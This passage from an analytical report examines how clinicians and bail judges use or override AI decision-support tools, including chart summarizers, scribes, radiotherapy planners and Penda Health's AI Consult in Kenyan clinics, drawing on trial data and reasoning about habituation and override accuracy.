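Staggered shifts would allow a better test. A doctor in the second hour of a shift and a colleague in the ninth hour, working in the same room, face the same crowd. If the colleague still opens the tool less often, crowding in the department cannot be the reason, although the colleague may have more unfinished cases. Experiments in which researchers set the workload can control for that as well.

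The fall in use from 68% to 30% over the month may have happened because the novelty wore off, the department became busier, or the keenest doctors happened to work more in the early weeks. Tiredness within a shift is a less likely explanation. Every shift starts again at hour zero, so tiredness could explain the fall only if doctors were working longer shifts by the end of the month or seeing more of their patients late in a shift. The comparison wing cannot help distinguish between these explanations because its doctors did not have the tool.

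Doctors may also have learned which patients SHAKED was useful for. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98, interval 1.58 to 5.63). If doctors opened the tool for 30% of other patients, they would have opened it for about 56% of radiology patients. Weekly figures for each kind of consultation would help to test this explanation. If use stayed steady for radiology but fell sharply elsewhere, doctors were probably becoming selective. An equal fall everywhere would more likely reflect fading novelty or a busier department.

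### Chart summaries that clinicians left unopened

The second trial ran for 90 days at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without an AI tool. The tool uses generative AI to summarize outpatients' charts and is made by Epic, whose record system many American hospitals use. *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, the trial's registration, describes a comparison of 284 clinicians, half with the tool and half without, before UCLA introduced it throughout its clinics. The main outcome was task load, a score based on clinicians' own answers about how demanding their work is.

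Unlike a recommendation, a chart summary proposes no action, so clinicians cannot override it, and the share of summaries they open is not a take rate. But when a recommendation appears inside a record system, a busy clinician must also first decide whether it is worth opening.

Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that clinicians used 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries the software generated. The share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. The group had about 142 clinicians, so there were about 525 summaries per clinician, and the average clinician used about 74 of them, or roughly one per working day.

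If the software produced about as many summaries each month, the share in the second month must have been close to 10.6% for the whole period to average 14.2%. Use would then have halved after the first month and stayed at about that level. This looks more like clinicians trying out a new feature and settling on a lower level of use than a gradual decline towards zero. A straight line through only the first and third months would instead predict that use would end within two months of the trial's end.

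Some clinicians stopped using the tool entirely. The share who were active in a given month fell from 88.7% to 66.2%, but this accounts for less than half of the decline in use. If active and inactive clinicians had similar numbers of summaries, active clinicians went from using about 24% of their summaries to about 16%.

Despite this, clinicians with the tool reported a task load 27.4 points lower on a 400-point scale, and slightly less exhaustion. They saved 1.2 seconds per encounter. Even if all of that saving came from encounters in which they used a summary, it would be only about eight seconds per use. Yesil Science finds it bizarre that clinicians would abandon a tool that eased their workload.

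The decline in use is less strange if the relief was partly imagined. Clinicians knew which group they were in, and people who get a new tool may report that their work is easier because they expect it to be. *Quantifying the Expectation–Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) cites research on 252 physicians with AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. Of the physicians, 86.5% believed they were spending less time on documentation, but overall their belief was unrelated to the measured change. Alternatively, a summary could make a long chart less tiring to read without making it quicker, and clinicians may have kept using the tool for the patients with the longest charts. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the fall in task load is weak evidence that the unopened summaries would have helped.

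Clinicians also had reasons to be wary. In the survey, 57.1% raised concerns about inaccurate information or other limitations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, tested an earlier Epic summary tool in 2024. In their comments on 147 summaries, they complained of missing information 46 times and of invented or wrong information only five times. Missing information is harder to detect because physicians have to go back to the chart to find it, and then they save little time. The tool ran on an early version of GPT-4 that could take in only a few notes at once. Newer models can take in far more, so some of those omissions may have disappeared, but physicians would still have to check to know.

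Whether clinicians keep using AI summaries seems to depend largely on what the summaries are for. *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (Lin, 2026) contains notes on a talk about a pilot at the Hartford health system, where outpatient use "dropped quickly" while hospital ward staff were delighted. On the wards, the software drafted an account of the patient's stay, and staff found everything they wanted in it. Outpatient clinicians found their summaries incomplete and less relevant. One summary mentioned a patient's weight loss but not the lung mass on a scan, because that version drew mainly on notes. Another ran to six paragraphs without covering all of the patient's 21 problems. Hartford shelved the outpatient version. Novelty should have worn off on the wards too, so it does not fully explain the outpatient decline, although a conference talk about a pilot is weak evidence.

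### AI scribes, and totals that hide individual use

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a UCLA trial of AI scribes, which write up what was said in the room but don't make recommendations. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 and randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or no scribe. Physicians used DAX in only 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%.

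According to Lobentanzer, about 15% of the physicians who had a scribe never used it. Assuming these physicians saw as many patients as their colleagues, the others used their scribes in 35% to 39% of visits. Most of the visits in which an available scribe went unused were therefore with physicians who had tried it.

Nabla cut the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no clear difference. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where physicians used it, it cut note-writing time in those visits by about a third (confidence interval 6% to 58%). But reported task load fell at least as much with DAX (39.9 points) as with Nabla (31.7 points). As with the chart summaries, time savings did not explain the relief physicians reported. Lukac and colleagues say that this finding needs confirmation in larger trials.

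They give use only for the two months as a whole, so they don't show a trend. In another scribe study that Lobentanzer reviews, the share of 332 physicians using a product called Abridge rose from 15% to 50% over eight weeks, and the share of notes written with it rose from 5% to 15%. This growth doesn't contradict the other trials, because nearly all of it came from physicians starting to use the scribe. A typical user wrote about a third of their notes with Abridge at the start and 30% at the end, so individual use stayed level or fell slightly. While a hospital is still signing people up, its total use can rise even if each person uses the tool less.

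### Radiotherapy plans in simulation and in live care

Acceptance can also drop before clinicians have had time to tire of a tool. In 2021 Chris McIntosh, Leigh Conroy and colleagues at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto published a test of an algorithm that plans radiotherapy for prostate cancer. A plan sets how much radiation each part of the tumour and the surrounding organs will receive. The algorithm had learned from the plans of 99 earlier patients, and it based each new plan on those of the most similar patients.

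University of Toronto's *U of T Researchers Examine Use of AI in Radiation Oncology* (2021) describes a comparison in which an oncologist chose between two plans for each patient, one made by a machine and one by a human specialist, without knowing which was which. Fifty patients had already finished treatment, so those choices were simulated. Another 50 were about to start and would receive the plan the oncologist chose. Oncologists picked the machine's plan in 83% of the simulated choices and 61% of the real ones.

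With so few patients, the true drop could be anywhere from about 5 to 39 percentage points. The plans do not seem to have got much worse. Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* reports that oncologists rated 92% of the machine's plans acceptable in the simulation and 86% in live care. Tom Purdie, the study's senior author, told Borfitz (2021), in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, that he thought physicians went back to the kind of plan they had used before when the two plans were of similar quality.

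Oncologists also passed over better machine-made plans more often in live care than in simulation. UroToday's *ASTRO 2022*, a summary of a talk by Alejandro Berlin, an oncologist on the team, reports that the machine's plan was better in about 80% of cases in both settings. Oncologists chose these better plans 92% of the time in the simulation but only 71% in live care. They therefore passed over a better plan for roughly 23 of every 100 live patients, compared with about 6 of every 100 in the simulation. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer*, a review article, adds that the judgement of which plan was better rested on measurements and a consensus of reviewers. The drop in live care is much stronger evidence of disuse than the falling use of SHAKED or the chart summaries, because reviewers had compared both options for the same patient.

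Since the oncologists did not know whether a human or the machine had made each plan, a simple dislike of algorithms is a less likely cause, though it is still possible because they could guess. Berlin reported that they tended to think a human had made the plan they preferred, even when the machine had. Besides the stakes, the two phases differed in their patients and in the number of oncologists, with seven in the first and nine in the second.

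Acceptance later recovered. Berlin said that oncologists chose the machine's plans for about 80% of the more than 100 patients who followed. The stakes were as high as before, so whatever caused the drop was not permanent. Borfitz's article suggests that the plans caught on because the hospital built them into planning software that oncologists already used and showed the results in the usual form. Validating the algorithm and making staff comfortable with it took more than two years, compared with about six months to write it.

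### What a short trial can miss

A short trial measures how people use a tool while it is new. It will overestimate later use if their interest fades and underestimate it if they need time to learn. Averaging over the trial makes these changes harder to see. If use of SHAKED fell steadily, it averaged about 49% over the four weeks, but a hospital that planned on that figure would have overestimated use even in the last week of the trial.

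Pilots also tend to involve unusual users. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant at a European university hospital. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it, about 17 each. After the hospital made it available to everyone, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, or about three per user per month. That figure may be too low because some users may have joined late, but the pilot was still a poor guide to how much an ordinary clinician would use the assistant. The assistant is often considered a success, with some justification, since more than half of clinicians used it at least weekly over five months. Trials may also come with reminders and a support team, and clinics in Kenya have tested one AI tool with and without a campaign to encourage its use.

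A longer trial would help, but it would not show why use changed. Wang and Baiocchi propose splitting a tool's total effect at any date into two parts. The immediate effect is what the tool does for someone who first gets it on that date. The habituation effect is the difference between someone who has had the tool all along and someone who has just received it. They define both in terms of patients' outcomes, but the same comparison works for how much clinicians use the tool.

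Suppose an emergency department gives a tool to a random half of its doctors in week 1 and to the other half in week 4. In week 4, the first group opens it for 30% of patients. If the second group opens it for 65%, repeated exposure has reduced use by 35 percentage points, because both groups are working in the same department in the same week. If the second group opens it for only 32%, the department has probably changed, and use would have been low in week 4 even if the tool had been new to everyone.

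Many trials decide at random for each patient, rather than for each doctor, whether the tool will appear. Each doctor therefore sees the tool only half as often, which slows any habituation. Suppose a doctor's willingness to follow advice falls by one percentage point for every ten recommendations. After 400 patients, a doctor who always has the tool will have lost 40 points, but a doctor in such a trial only about 20. The trial will therefore overstate how often doctors would follow the advice in routine use.

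Habituation can also do harm by leading clinicians to accept all of a tool's advice without checking it. If a tool helps at first and then stops helping, this may be the reason, or clinicians may have begun to ignore good advice. Patients' outcomes would look the same in either case, but a hospital would need to respond differently to each. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing clinicians to find out which has happened.

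The full design staggers when clinicians lose the tool as well as when they get it, to test whether their own skills have improved or deteriorated in the meantime. It needs at least two clinicians for every time period, so a four-week trial with weekly changes could in principle run with eight. But only one clinician would then follow each pattern of starting and stopping, and that person's habits could easily be mistaken for the effect of the tool.

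## One AI tool in Kenyan clinics, with and without a campaign to use it

At Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians opened an AI tool more often over the months but did not act on much of its good advice. Penda then rebuilt the tool and ran a campaign to get clinicians to act on it. Researchers have studied the tool only at Penda, before, during and immediately after the campaign.

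The clinics stay open day and night and handle about 400,000 visits a year. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a team that may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask. The tool, AI Consult, sends the visit notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI language model and shows the clinician the reply.

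### A button that clinicians had to press

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. To use it, clinicians had to click a button in the patient's record and choose what kind of advice they wanted. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians did so in 4% of visits at the start and 47% eight months later. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) put uptake of this version at about 60% of visits. The higher figure may describe later months or leave out dental and laboratory visits, in which clinicians hardly ever used the tool.

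Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed 42 staff, 26 of them clinical officers. Clinicians first judged whether a case looked familiar, and if it did, they might not press the button. Six interviewees used the tool only for complex or unclear cases, and ten occasionally used it to confirm a decision. One compared using the tool to using a calculator when "one plus one is instantly two when done mentally".

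Other reasons had more to do with the advice itself, which sometimes included drugs that nobody could buy in Kenya or departed from the national protocol for treating dehydration. Four people had seen the tool mistake one medicine for another, such as a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. The network was often slow. Seven people remembered being sceptical at first or afraid that the tool would replace them, and said that training and help from colleagues had changed their minds. After clinicians complained that the answers were too long, Penda added a one-paragraph summary, which came to account for 61% of all requests.

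Obong'o and colleagues conclude that clinicians' overconfidence makes a tool of this kind less useful, because a clinician who doesn't realize they have missed something has no reason to ask for help. That is plausible, although interviews cannot show how often the confident clinicians were wrong.

### Good advice and unchanged notes

Clinicians who asked the tool for advice often did not use it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors compared clinicians' notes before and after the advice in 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The panel rated the advice helpful in 86% of visits, but clinicians changed nothing in 62%.

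Many of those clinicians had nothing important to change, since 63% of the original notes contained no safety concern. But in 362 visits, the notes contained a risk to the patient and the advice would have helped, yet the clinician did not act on it. Clinicians removed or reduced the risk in only 118 visits. Harmful advice appeared in 115 visits, and Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of it, compared with 22% of the beneficial advice.

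At least part of the difference between 58% and 22% reflects people's reluctance to change a decision they have already made, rather than a preference for bad advice. When the researchers reviewed the most serious of the harmful cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians can follow advice like that by doing nothing, but to follow a useful warning they have to rewrite the plan, which they may have already explained to the patient.

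Penda's quality team had checked 100 replies earlier and found none harmful. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, as the outside panel judged, the chance of finding none in 100 would be less than one in 3,000. Either the two groups applied different standards or they looked at different kinds of advice (the outside panel reviewed only the longest type). The quality team agreed that clinicians had often failed to follow correct advice.

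### A second version that runs in the background

Penda released the second version in January 2025. Clinicians no longer have to ask for advice, because the software checks their notes as they write. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell they can choose to open, or a red pop-up they must acknowledge before continuing. They can still leave their decision unchanged. Njeri told NPR about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose who seemed to have a cold until a yellow alert flagged a fast heart rate. She listened to the baby's chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

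Korom and colleagues report that Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next, and going back on that was awkward. The check now runs whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on. This timing also caused trouble in testing, because acknowledging one alert set off a check of the half-written notes in the next box, which could produce another alert, and so on.

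The threshold for a red alert was just as important, because setting it too low risked alert fatigue. Penda kept red alerts for missing vital signs, since a clinician cannot sensibly choose tests without them. It was more lenient about real gaps in the patient's history, because filling them all would have required far more thorough note-taking than the clinics were used to. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives another example, an alert about missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda's clinicians do not routinely take.

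Advice also has to arrive before the clinician moves on. Penda used GPT-4o, a fast model, because it valued speed over the better reasoning of slower models. But replies became much slower when dozens of clinicians used the tool at once. Testing had not revealed this, and Penda discovered it only by sitting in with clinicians at every site. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

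At first the screen showed nothing when the notes were in order, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still on its way. The green tick fixed this by showing that they could carry on.

### The "left in red" rate

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in the background and recorded its alerts without showing them, so Penda could see how often clinicians fixed a problem without being told about it.

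Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red when last checked. For example, a clinician might leave out the vital signs and get a red alert. If the clinician adds them, the software checks again and will probably show yellow or green. If the clinician acknowledges the alert but changes nothing, the visit counts as left in red. A high rate could mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them or disagreed with them.

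Red was still associated with more errors in diagnosis and treatment. When independent doctors rated a sample of visits, they found a diagnostic error in 46% of those in which the diagnosis was left in red, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. For treatment the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. For tests, the colour made no difference. But in more than half of the visits in which the diagnosis was left in red, the doctors found no diagnostic error.

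In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended in red. Over the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts did only slightly better than those who could not. Penda read the alerts, found them generally good, and concluded that clinicians were ignoring advice they should have taken.

Some clinicians may never have seen the tool's advice. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in this period, and the software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the system did not yet display red alerts reliably or record acknowledgements.

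### Coaching, champions and rankings

In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. In training sessions, clinical leaders presented real cases in which a colleague had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Each clinic had a champion, a respected clinician who explained the tool to colleagues and coached them every week. Some clinicians usually wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, which was too late for advice about the prescription, so coaches persuaded them to write during the visit. Penda also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and told them which tenth of their peers they ranked in. Many were surprised by their rank.

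By the end of the study, the rate had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool and remained at 40% in the control group. The share of visits in which the first check came up red also fell, from 45% to 35%, among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the control group. If clinicians with the tool had cleared their red checks only as often as the control group did, about 28% to 31% of their visits would have ended in red. Roughly half of the 20-point difference therefore came from notes that initially raised fewer problems, and the other half came from clinicians acting on the alerts they got.

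Korom and colleagues take the first half as a sign that clinicians were learning, and they may be right. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to keep the screen green. By the end, notes were about 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the control group.

The campaign worked least well on the clinicians who most needed to improve. Among clinicians with the tool, the tenth with the lowest rates went from leaving 20% or less of their visits in red to leaving none. Most others also improved, but the tenth with the highest rates slipped back towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that this group had lost interest. A ranking gives good performers a reason to keep their rates low, but clinicians who no longer care about the tool can ignore their rank as well.

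### Fewer errors, and an uncertain cause

To find out whether any of this improved care, 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the reduction in errors relative to the control group, before and after the campaign began.

| Type of error | First month | March and April |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
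| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The reductions in March and April are all statistically significant, but treatment errors remained common. The published figures imply that they fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. The raters agreed with one another only modestly, with kappa values between 0.22 and 0.29. Patients did not report a clear difference when Penda phoned them eight days later, with 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others not feeling better.

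Korom and colleagues write that the tool had a significantly greater effect once the campaign was under way, but their confidence intervals support this only weakly. By a rough calculation from those intervals, chance alone would produce a change in the effect as large as the one they found about 7% of the time for treatment and 18% of the time for diagnosis. Only the change for history-taking passes the usual 5% test, and it barely does. The effect on tests became slightly smaller.

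The fall in the left-in-red rate is much clearer, but the campaign was not its only possible cause. During February, Penda also made the software faster, adjusted its thresholds and fixed alerts that had failed to appear, and clinicians were getting used to the tool. The control group rules out causes that would have affected both groups, such as a change in the season or the patients. Comparing the groups cannot separate the effects of coaching and faster software, because only clinicians with the tool got either, and they got both.

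Visits took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it, and the difference was largest in visits with many checks. A clinician with a full waiting room who spends three extra minutes on each patient has a good reason to acknowledge an alert and move on.

### A randomised trial without added incentives

A second study began in the same network four days after that one ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version of the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The researchers added no incentives or enforcement to encourage use. They mainly wanted to know whether the tool reduced treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed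 emergency care or came to harm.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no significant difference, though a modest benefit remains possible. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's.

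The trial was unlikely to detect a modest benefit, because the researchers had planned for a tool that would halve the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Another co-author, Alastair Denniston, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many illnesses in primary care get better by themselves, so even much better decisions may change few outcomes.

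Better care might even have raised the failure rate slightly. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. A patient who doesn't get an unnecessary antibiotic may be more likely to come back, which the trial could count as a failure. The same expectation gives clinicians a reason to ignore advice against prescribing.

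The notes did improve. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and with the tool the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But clinicians with the tool prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often as those without it, and they diagnosed high blood pressure and malnutrition at similar rates. The screen let them copy suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Antibiotics cost 15 cents less per patient with the tool, a sign that care did change, while running the model cost 4 cents.

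### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, and its findings are the most direct evidence of an adoption gap at Penda. It rated 49.4% of the advice as definitely safe and appropriate and another 42.4% as mostly so, for a total of 91.8%. It rated 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and 4.0% as neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel found 71.6% of their decisions unjustified.

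A flow diagram in the paper by Agweyu and colleagues shows where the unjustified decisions arose.

| Clinician's response | Decisions | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

Clinicians who had taken some of the advice made about two thirds of the unjustified decisions, and those who had rejected it outright made less than a third. Over-reliance seems to have been rare, since the panel objected to only 15 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice in full. At least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice the panel had rated as appropriate, even if every other piece of advice led to an unjustified decision.

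The take rate is thus 19.5% if only full use counts, or 76.8% if partial use counts too. Partial use is common partly because one alert can contain several suggestions. In an example OpenAI published, a patient with tonsillitis also had untreated anaemia. The alert recommended reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for the cause, considering iron tests and including anaemia in the treatment plan. A clinician who adds the diagnosis but skips the iron tests has dealt with the main problem but followed only part of the advice.

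Reviewers worked from records, so some departures from the advice that look unjustified may have been sensible. A clinician may have known, for example, that a patient could not pay for a test. In the survey that followed the 2025 study, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Another got them after giving a single immediate dose, because the software classed the treatment as incomplete. Njeri finds the advice helpful only about half the time, though she says the rest is seldom wrong. But information missing from the records would have to be very common to explain why the panel accepted only 18 of 232 refusals.

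### What the two studies can say about the campaign

Comparing the two studies doesn't show whether the campaign helped, because they measured different things. One found that errors fell while Penda was coaching its clinicians, and the other found that patients did no better once Penda relied on the software alone. Both studies found better-rated decisions but no significant benefit for patients.

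If anything, the ratings improved more in the trial. Expressed as odds, they improved by 74% for diagnosis and 71% for treatment, compared with 29% and about a third in the 2025 study after the campaign began. The studies used different panels and scales, so this does not show that the campaign was useless. But there is no sign that the tool stopped affecting decisions without added encouragement.

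Many of the trial's clinicians had probably been through the campaign only weeks earlier and may have kept the habits they learned. Unless the trial's random assignment took account of the earlier groups, about half of the coached clinicians would have ended up in the control group, where those habits would have made the tool look less effective. Penda also continued its usual audits and performance feedback. The trial therefore shows how the tool performed soon after a campaign, in a network that already monitored its staff closely. A clinic that only installed the software might benefit less.

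Visit times are weak evidence that clinicians engaged less during the trial. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas the tool had added more than three minutes to visits in the earlier study. Without the campaign, clinicians may have spent less time on the alerts, or they may have become quicker at dealing with them. The left-in-red rate might have helped show which explanation was right, but the trial instead reported how clinicians responded to a sample of red alerts, and the two measures cannot be converted into each other.

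OpenAI funded the 2025 study, selected the doctors who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. In its own account of the study, OpenAI concludes that model performance "is no longer the limiting factor", a conclusion that suits its interests as a company that sells models. The raters did not know which visits involved the tool, which limits how much OpenAI's funding could have affected the error counts. The funding could more easily have influenced how much credit the paper gives the campaign. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in the trial. Two of the trial's authors, who also led the 2025 study, hold stock options in Penda.

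A direct test would give every clinician the same version of the tool and coach only some of them, chosen at random. The left-in-red rate could be calculated from the logs with little extra work. But champions work alongside everyone in a clinic, so uncoached clinicians would pick up some of the coaching. One clinician in the 2025 survey noticed a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool. Choosing whole clinics at random would reduce that problem, but Penda has only 16, and in September 2024 their use of the first version ranged from about 41% to 81% of consultations. With eight clinics in each group and differences that large between them, the test could detect the campaign's effect only if it were very large.

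## Records of overrides and whether they were mistakes

While Penda's reviewers judged refusals from written notes, researchers who study courts, shops and warehouses have tried to judge overrides by their results. The logs they use record each recommendation, what the operator did and what happened next. They can't record what would have happened if the operator had taken the option they turned down, so researchers have to estimate it.

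### The outcome of the path not taken

In many American courts, software scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. If a judge releases a defendant against the recommendation, the court can observe whether either happens, but if the judge detains the defendant, it can't observe what would have happened after a release. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this the selective label problem.

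The simple remedy of assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score may understate their risk. A judge may have detained them because of something the software did not know, such as a threat against a witness, and then they would probably have behaved worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) shows how much the results depend on this assumption. If we assume only that the detained defendants' behaviour lay somewhere between perfect and uniformly bad, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

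Judges also differ in how many people they are willing to jail. A lenient judge may agree with the software about who is risky and still override it often. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If the judge ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, the defendants each releases will have the same misconduct rate, however often the judge overrides the software.

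The algorithm's misconduct rate can be estimated because the court's rota assigns judges to defendants more or less at random. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 20% of those released commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released the 80% with the lowest scores, including some whom this judge detained. Other judges saw similar low-scoring defendants and released more of them. Suppose judges who release 80% of the low scorers see misconduct in 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 16%. Extending a straight line through those points gives a rate of 18% if every low scorer is released, which is the estimate for the algorithm. This judge's overrides therefore made the misconduct rate two percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm.

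The line might bend before it reaches full release, but the extrapolation is short because many judges release nearly all the defendants with low scores. The method also gave similar results when Angelova and colleagues extrapolated in other ways.

### Bail judges who overrode the software

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges departed from the software's recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants the software recommended detaining, while 12% of those it recommended releasing stayed in jail. Recommendations to release were about five times as common as recommendations to detain, so detentions against the advice slightly outnumbered releases against it.

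Some of those detentions may have been unintended, because the study counts defendants who could not pay bail as detained even if the judge expected them to pay and go home. The judges with the worst results set cash bail more often than the best ones, and Angelova and colleagues suspect that this led those judges to jail some low-risk people and free some high-risk ones by mistake.

At the release rates the judges chose, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. About six judges, or 10% of judges, beat the algorithm. The figures for individual judges are too noisy to identify those six reliably, so the court could not let only the good judges override.

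The better and worse judges overrode the advice at similar rates, so override rates could not be used to tell them apart either. Both groups overrode it at similar risk scores and for defendants whose recorded data looked alike. They also had similar politics and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better and worse judges seem to differ in how they used information the software didn't have. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' release decisions using only the data the software had. The better judges outperformed this model, which suggests that the other facts they considered were useful. The worse judges did worse than the model, so they would have done better by applying their usual habits consistently.

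Most of this private information was in the same report as the recommendation. The report listed facts the software ignored, such as a detailed description of the charges, where the defendant lived, and any warning from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the officer's warnings, which predict a good deal. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant was arrested for serious violence while on release. The extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct.

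In a survey, the worse judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay. With only 62 judges, these differences are suggestive at best.

The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so an override would still be an error by the court's own standard if the judge made it for a reason the study did not measure. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and violent offences. However, new arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they depend partly on where the police are looking.

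### Courts where the advice was weaker

Other research on courts is less favourable to the software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of a risk score in court. It covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, which is widely used in the United States. When judges saw the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without it.

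One reason may be that the advice was no better than the judges' own judgement. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed the trial and found that following the recommendations alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than unaided judges' decisions did. Many overrides in that court may therefore have corrected recommendations that were too harsh.

Pretrial risk tools are only moderately accurate. A standard measure is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to commit misconduct gets a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. A review of six American pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools give the wrong defendant the higher score in roughly three of every ten such pairs.

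More sophisticated software might do better. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated bail decisions by a machine-learning model and found that it could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. But those judges never saw the model's advice, so the study shows that unaided judges made mistakes but provides little evidence about overrides. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes. Replacing only the decisions where they made such mistakes improved results, but whether replacing every decision did so depended on how much one minds jailing people.

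Judges often override recommendations, but they still respond to them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Recommendations of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. Following recommendations more often does not necessarily make decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

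### Drug alerts and the benchmark of chance

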